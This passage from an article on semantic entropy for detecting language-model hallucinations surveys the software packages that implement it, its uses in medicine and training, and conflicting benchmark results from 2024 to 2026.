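Two open-source Python packages let people use semantic entropy without writing the code themselves. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which appeared within a year of the 2023 semantic entropy paper, describes the older one. It includes a library of 19 methods or families of methods, a script for comparing them and a demonstration website that shows a confidence score beside each chatbot answer. The paper lists semantic entropy as a white-box method with "high" computing needs. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the website offered only methods that work from text, such as counting clusters. The developers later used the package to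 compare methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024).

LM-Polygraph mainly serves researchers, while UQLM, from the American healthcare company CVS Health, is for people building applications. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a package that sends a question to a model, collects the answers and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. The package includes both the discrete and the standard version of semantic entropy. It can also choose an answer by taking the most common wording from the most probable cluster.

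By November 2026, the package also had a version of semantic entropy for long texts, according to UQLM's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. Another addition adapts consistency scores to computer code by comparing what programs do instead of what sentences mean. This keeps the central idea of semantic entropy, since two programs can look different and still behave identically.

UQLM offers semantic entropy as one of many scores, but its ready-made ensemble does not include it. That ensemble combines exact matches between answers, a check for contradictions and the model's evaluation of its own answer. Users can also build an ensemble from any of the scores and tune the weights on questions with known answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) found that a tuned ensemble typically beat its individual components.

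The use of semantic entropy in live products is harder to establish. PyData Global's *UQLM* (2025), the description of a conference talk by CVS Health staff, offers advice for production systems, such as blocking doubtful answers, adding warnings to them or sending them to a person. The speakers also said that scattered tools had held back adoption of uncertainty methods. Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, has published a guide to the UQLM package, *UQLM Confidence & Hallucination Risk*. These documents show that companies consider the methods worth packaging and supporting, but neither names a deployed product that uses semantic entropy.

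### How overviews describe it

Researchers often treat semantic entropy as the method that new ones should outperform. Zhao and colleagues call it a "gold standard" and designed semantic structural entropy to improve on it. Practical guides present it as one of several tools. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), written at the Canadian bank CIBC, lists it under uncertainty estimation, alongside checks against outside sources and monitoring of a model's internal states.

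Pesaranghader and Li define semantic entropy differently from the original work. They describe it as uncertainty in "semantic embedding space" and tell the reader to convert the answers to embeddings and cluster those, whereas Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues grouped answers by mutual entailment. The formula is the same, but the two methods may produce different clusters. In Pesaranghader and Li's example, there are four answers that the bank's quarterly profit rose and one that it didn't, which gives an entropy of 0.50. An entailment model should separate these easily, but an embedding model might put all five in one cluster, giving an entropy of zero, because contradictory answers can have similar embeddings.

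A paper that cites the work on semantic entropy may use the method, change it, test a rival against it or only mention it. Citation counts therefore show that the work is well known, but not how many people use the method or how well it performs.

Pesaranghader and Li also raise the problem of confident, repeated errors. To address it, they recommend expected calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy over many answers. This measure can reveal that a model is overconfident in general, but it requires known correct answers and describes the model's answers as a group, so it can't identify which confident answer is wrong.

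### Medicine and training

Kossen and Gal, from the original team, worked with Jahan Penny-Dimri and others on a 2025 preprint about using semantic entropy to reduce safety risks in women's health. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, cites this preprint. In *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) suggest semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical systems but give no figures for how well it would work. They also point out that reasoning models can take 5 to 10 seconds to respond, which is too slow for high-volume tasks. Semantic entropy would add to the computing burden because it requires sampling each answer several times.

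Researchers have also used agreement between answers to train models. Reinforcement learning usually needs a known answer or a separate judge to decide which outputs to reward. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with clusters of answers that share a meaning. Its method, entropy-minimized policy optimization (EMPO), samples a group of answers to each question, clusters them and gives each one a reward equal to its cluster's share of the group.

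For example, if seven answers fall into clusters of four, two and one, each answer in those clusters gets a reward of 4/7, 2/7 or 1/7 respectively. The average reward per answer is 3/7, so training makes the four matching answers more likely and the other three less likely. Simple text-matching rules compared the final answers to mathematics questions. For more general questions, a small language model could judge whether two answers meant the same.

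Without any marked answers, the training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%. It also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Zhang and colleagues think the models learned to choose good lines of reasoning they already had, and did not acquire new skills. This is plausible, since the method can only reinforce answers that the model already gives fairly often.

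If the most common answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake. To limit this, the group skipped questions with very high entropy, where the majority answer is unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where further training could cause overconfidence. The training can still reinforce a wrong majority answer on questions of moderate entropy.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers a more cautious use of semantic entropy in training. In this approach, disagreement between answers to a question signals that the reward may be too noisy to justify a large change to the model.

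Training a model to give consistent answers could also make semantic entropy less useful for checking it afterwards. If the remaining errors become more consistent, they will have lower entropy and be harder to detect.

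## How semantic entropy fared in independent comparisons, 2024 to 2026

Most of the scores given so far come from Farquhar and his colleagues or from researchers proposing alternatives, and both could choose settings that suited their own method. Outside groups have since run broader comparisons, though some also had a method to promote. In these tests, semantic entropy ranged from being the best single method to doing no better than guessing.

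### Short and long answers

Vashurin and colleagues first posted their benchmark in 2024. It covers eleven tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation, and its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR).

Semantic entropy's rank depended on output length. For outputs of 3 to 6 characters, it had a PRR of 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the plain probability of the model's answer. For outputs of 139 to 210 characters, semantic entropy had 0.68 and the answer's probability had 0.38, but a score computed from a similarity graph did better than both, at 0.78.

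This is probably because there is usually only one way to write a very short answer. If a model gives option "B" a probability of 0.6, that probability already measures its confidence in the meaning, and ten samples can only estimate that probability, with a typical error of about 0.15. In longer answers, the probability spreads over many wordings, so grouping them by meaning becomes worthwhile. The benchmark lists the 2023 version of semantic entropy, so the 2024 estimator might have done better.

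In their benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues did not apply semantic entropy to individual claims within a text, because resampled texts can differ so much that some omit the claim. Farquhar and colleagues had avoided this problem by asking separate questions about each claim, but the benchmark does not include that version.

### Grading by wording or by a judge

Many papers grade answers with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure that can mark a right answer wrong just for being longer than the reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much this had distorted the field's results. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and drew ten samples per question to compute semantic entropy. They graded every answer with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini.

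To check the graders, three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers, including many on which the two graders disagreed. Against the human labels, the judge had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, and ROUGE-L had 0.57. Both would probably score higher on ordinary answers, because the sample was chosen to include hard cases.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three datasets. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. EigenScore measures how much the model's hidden states vary between samples.

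| Uncertainty score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Better grading moved semantic entropy from third to first among the study's six scores on Llama, and from second to first on Mistral. Its result on Mistral fell by 0.07, but most of the others fell further.

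When the prompt included five worked examples, however, perplexity overtook semantic entropy on Llama, by 0.784 to 0.773. Janiak and colleagues also report that simple measures, such as the average length of the answers or the variation in length, can match or beat semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues had found that longer answers produce more clusters, so some of semantic entropy's signal may come from length.

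### Opposite results in 2026

Two studies from the first half of 2026 differ on how good semantic entropy is. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, BioASQ and a set of open-ended medical exam questions, with 150 test questions per dataset. They computed the discrete version of semantic entropy with DeBERTa, using ten samples per question.

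In the paper's tests, semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC of any single method on all three datasets, at 0.83, 0.76 and 0.70. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong scored 0.80, 0.72 and 0.66.

A system that uses semantic entropy to decide which questions to answer needs a threshold below which few answers are wrong. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many right answers and many wrong ones had an entropy of almost exactly zero, so no threshold could separate them. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the system had to decline nearly every question to bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 15%.

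Phillips and colleagues recommend combining semantic entropy with the correctness probe, but in their detailed results, adding the probe raised semantic entropy's AUROC in only five of the twelve pairings of model and dataset and lowered it in the other seven. AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.91 with Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA but fell from 0.77 to 0.63 with Ministral 8B on the medical questions.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger comparison, with 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four main models. Semantic entropy did poorly. These are the average AUROCs on the question-answering datasets.

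| Uncertainty score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |

Perplexity needs only one answer, and in a test on 100 examples it took 4.5 seconds, compared with 444 seconds for semantic entropy. Perplexity still scored higher with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on all seven datasets that the group tried. The word-overlap result is stronger evidence against the idea behind semantic entropy, because the word-overlap score uses the same samples but ignores their meaning.

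Details in the appendices affect how to read these figures. The group used RoBERTa to judge entailment because DeBERTa would not run on its system. It also trained its "semantic entropy probes" on answers marked right or wrong, although a summary table lists semantic entropy as their training signal. The probes' scores, such as 0.81 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, are therefore results for an ordinary accuracy probe.

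The third detail is that Li and colleagues use the test set to decide the direction of each score, following a common rule. None of the more than 1,000 results by dataset is below 0.5, although many are close to it. This strongly suggests that they reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round, so that 0.45 would appear as 0.55. If so, the benchmark makes weak detectors look better than they are, and semantic entropy's 0.51 on mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B may include reversed results that were worse than guessing.

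### Why the same method scores so differently

Two Llama models appear in more than one of these studies, which allows a closer comparison on TriviaQA.

| Study | Model | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.664 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.832 | 0.789 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.709 | 0.910 |

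The best-performing method changes even though the model and the dataset stay the same. Perplexity's results change as much as semantic entropy's, but perplexity involves no sampling or clustering, so part of the explanation must lie in the answers or in how the researchers graded them.

Experiments have measured some of the possible causes:

- **Target model.** With everything else fixed, Phillips and colleagues got TriviaQA scores from 0.75 with Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 with Llama 3.2 3B.
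- **Grading.** Switching from ROUGE-L to a judge moved semantic entropy's average by 0.01 on Llama and 0.07 on Mistral. This can't explain the table above, since all three groups used a language model as the judge.
- **Number of samples.** Li and colleagues drew five samples and the others ten. In the tests by Ciosek and colleagues, most of the benefit seemed to come from the first few samples, so the step from five to ten probably matters less.
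- **Comparison of meanings.** Hoche and colleagues gained a lot by changing only this step, and Farquhar and colleagues very little. No one has compared RoBERTa with DeBERTa in Li's set-up.
- **Answer length.** The results of Vashurin and colleagues show that it matters, but answers of different lengths also come from different tasks.

Other explanations are conjecture. For instance, the studies treat refusals differently. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, while Li and colleagues leave such answers out. A model that consistently declines a question has low entropy and probably low perplexity too, so counting refusals as errors would hurt both scores.

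The way Li and colleagues weight the samples may also matter. They weight each one by its total probability and do not mention adjusting for length, which Farquhar and colleagues did. Suppose two samples of 20 tokens each have different meanings and log-probabilities of −20 and −25. Without the adjustment, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the entropy is only 0.04. With it, the weights are 0.56 and 0.44, and the entropy is 0.69. When answers are long, leaving out the adjustment can therefore let one sample dominate and hide the disagreement. This would fit the result on mathematics, where the models wrote out their reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.51 on mathematics, while an entropy score without clustering reached 0.76.

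Researchers sometimes change several of these choices at once, as Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) did in a five-language test, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They replaced the entailment model with a multilingual encoder and put two answers in the same cluster if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.75. On factual questions, they counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer as a string.

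They found that detectors lost much less accuracy than the models did when the language changed from English to Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. A classifier reading the model's internal states beat the sampling methods, including semantic entropy, but it had the advantage of learning from labelled answers. The clustering may also have held semantic entropy back. It grouped answers using a similarity threshold of 0.75, which native speakers helped to choose. Hoche and colleagues tested an encoder that gave answers with different key facts an average similarity of 0.91. If the multilingual encoder resembles that one, the threshold would merge many right answers with wrong ones.

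Multiple-choice questions are another difficult case. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that semantic entropy with entailment clustering was close to chance on two sets of four-option questions. If the answers are only letters, an entailment model may have too little text to compare their meanings. For a rival detector, Li and colleagues replaced the letters with the full text of the options, but they don't describe doing this for semantic entropy.

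### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues warned that their method would miss errors that a model makes every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. The share with the same meaning in all ten must be at least as high.

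*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separated errors that a model repeats across samples from those that vary, and tested four types of detector on the repeated ones. All four performed poorly. As models grew, the varying errors became much rarer, while the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes overall, but semantic entropy will be able to detect a smaller share of them. Different models often repeat different errors, so the researchers added evidence from a second model's hidden states, which improved detection significantly.

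A related weakness appears within a single long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. For four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti compared the semantic entropy of the first claim in a run of unsupported claims with that of the claims immediately after it.

The later claims scored 28% to 34% lower than the earlier ones. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also nearly four times as many later claims (10,900 against 2,858). Chakrabarti argues that once a model has written something false, it builds on that error and quickly becomes confident again.

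This experiment covers successive errors within one text, so it doesn't measure how often the same error recurs when the question is asked again. It also reports semantic entropy only for unsupported claims. If true claims late in an answer also score lower, semantic entropy could still rank unsupported claims above true ones. The result therefore shows a weaker warning signal, but not how many errors the method would miss.

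The tendency of unsupported claims to follow one another may matter more for larger models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. With the largest, which had 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. But Chakrabarti ran all of the models with their reasoning mode off, and extending the trend to much larger models is a guess.

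### Very small and very new models

The evidence on very small models conflicts. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), Qwen 0.5B chose D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, which suggests complete certainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The correct answer was B, so semantic entropy was the better warning. But if the model had been certain of D, all five samples would almost certainly have been D, so the two measurements probably used different sampling settings.

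In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found that semantic entropy gave right answers higher scores than wrong ones, the reverse of what it should do, on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The test used five sampled answers per question and 50 questions from each of three domains. Hallucination rates differed between domains by a factor of 37, and the main detection scores pool all three. If answers varied more in the easiest domain, pooling could reverse the ranking even if semantic entropy worked within each domain.

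*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the bank BNY of GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these comparisons. Across seven datasets of 30 to 200 examples, standard semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62, far below the 0.79 in the *Nature* paper. A score computed from the token probabilities of repeated samples had higher AUROCs on all seven, from 0.56 to 0.81.

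The low scores come partly from wrong answers for which all the samples fell into a single cluster, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong, depending on the dataset. Pawar and colleagues formed the clusters from embeddings, with similarity thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95. When they applied von Neumann entropy to the same similarities without clustering, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. The samples for those two datasets therefore differed in informative ways that the clustering had hidden. On SQuAD, the score rose only from 0.48 to 0.55, so clustering explains less of the low score there.

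Zhao and colleagues had obtained much better results for discrete semantic entropy on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the poor results on GPT-5.4 don't show that the method fails on newer models in general. No published test seems to cover models newer than GPT-5.4 or to isolate the effect of letting a model reason at length before it answers.
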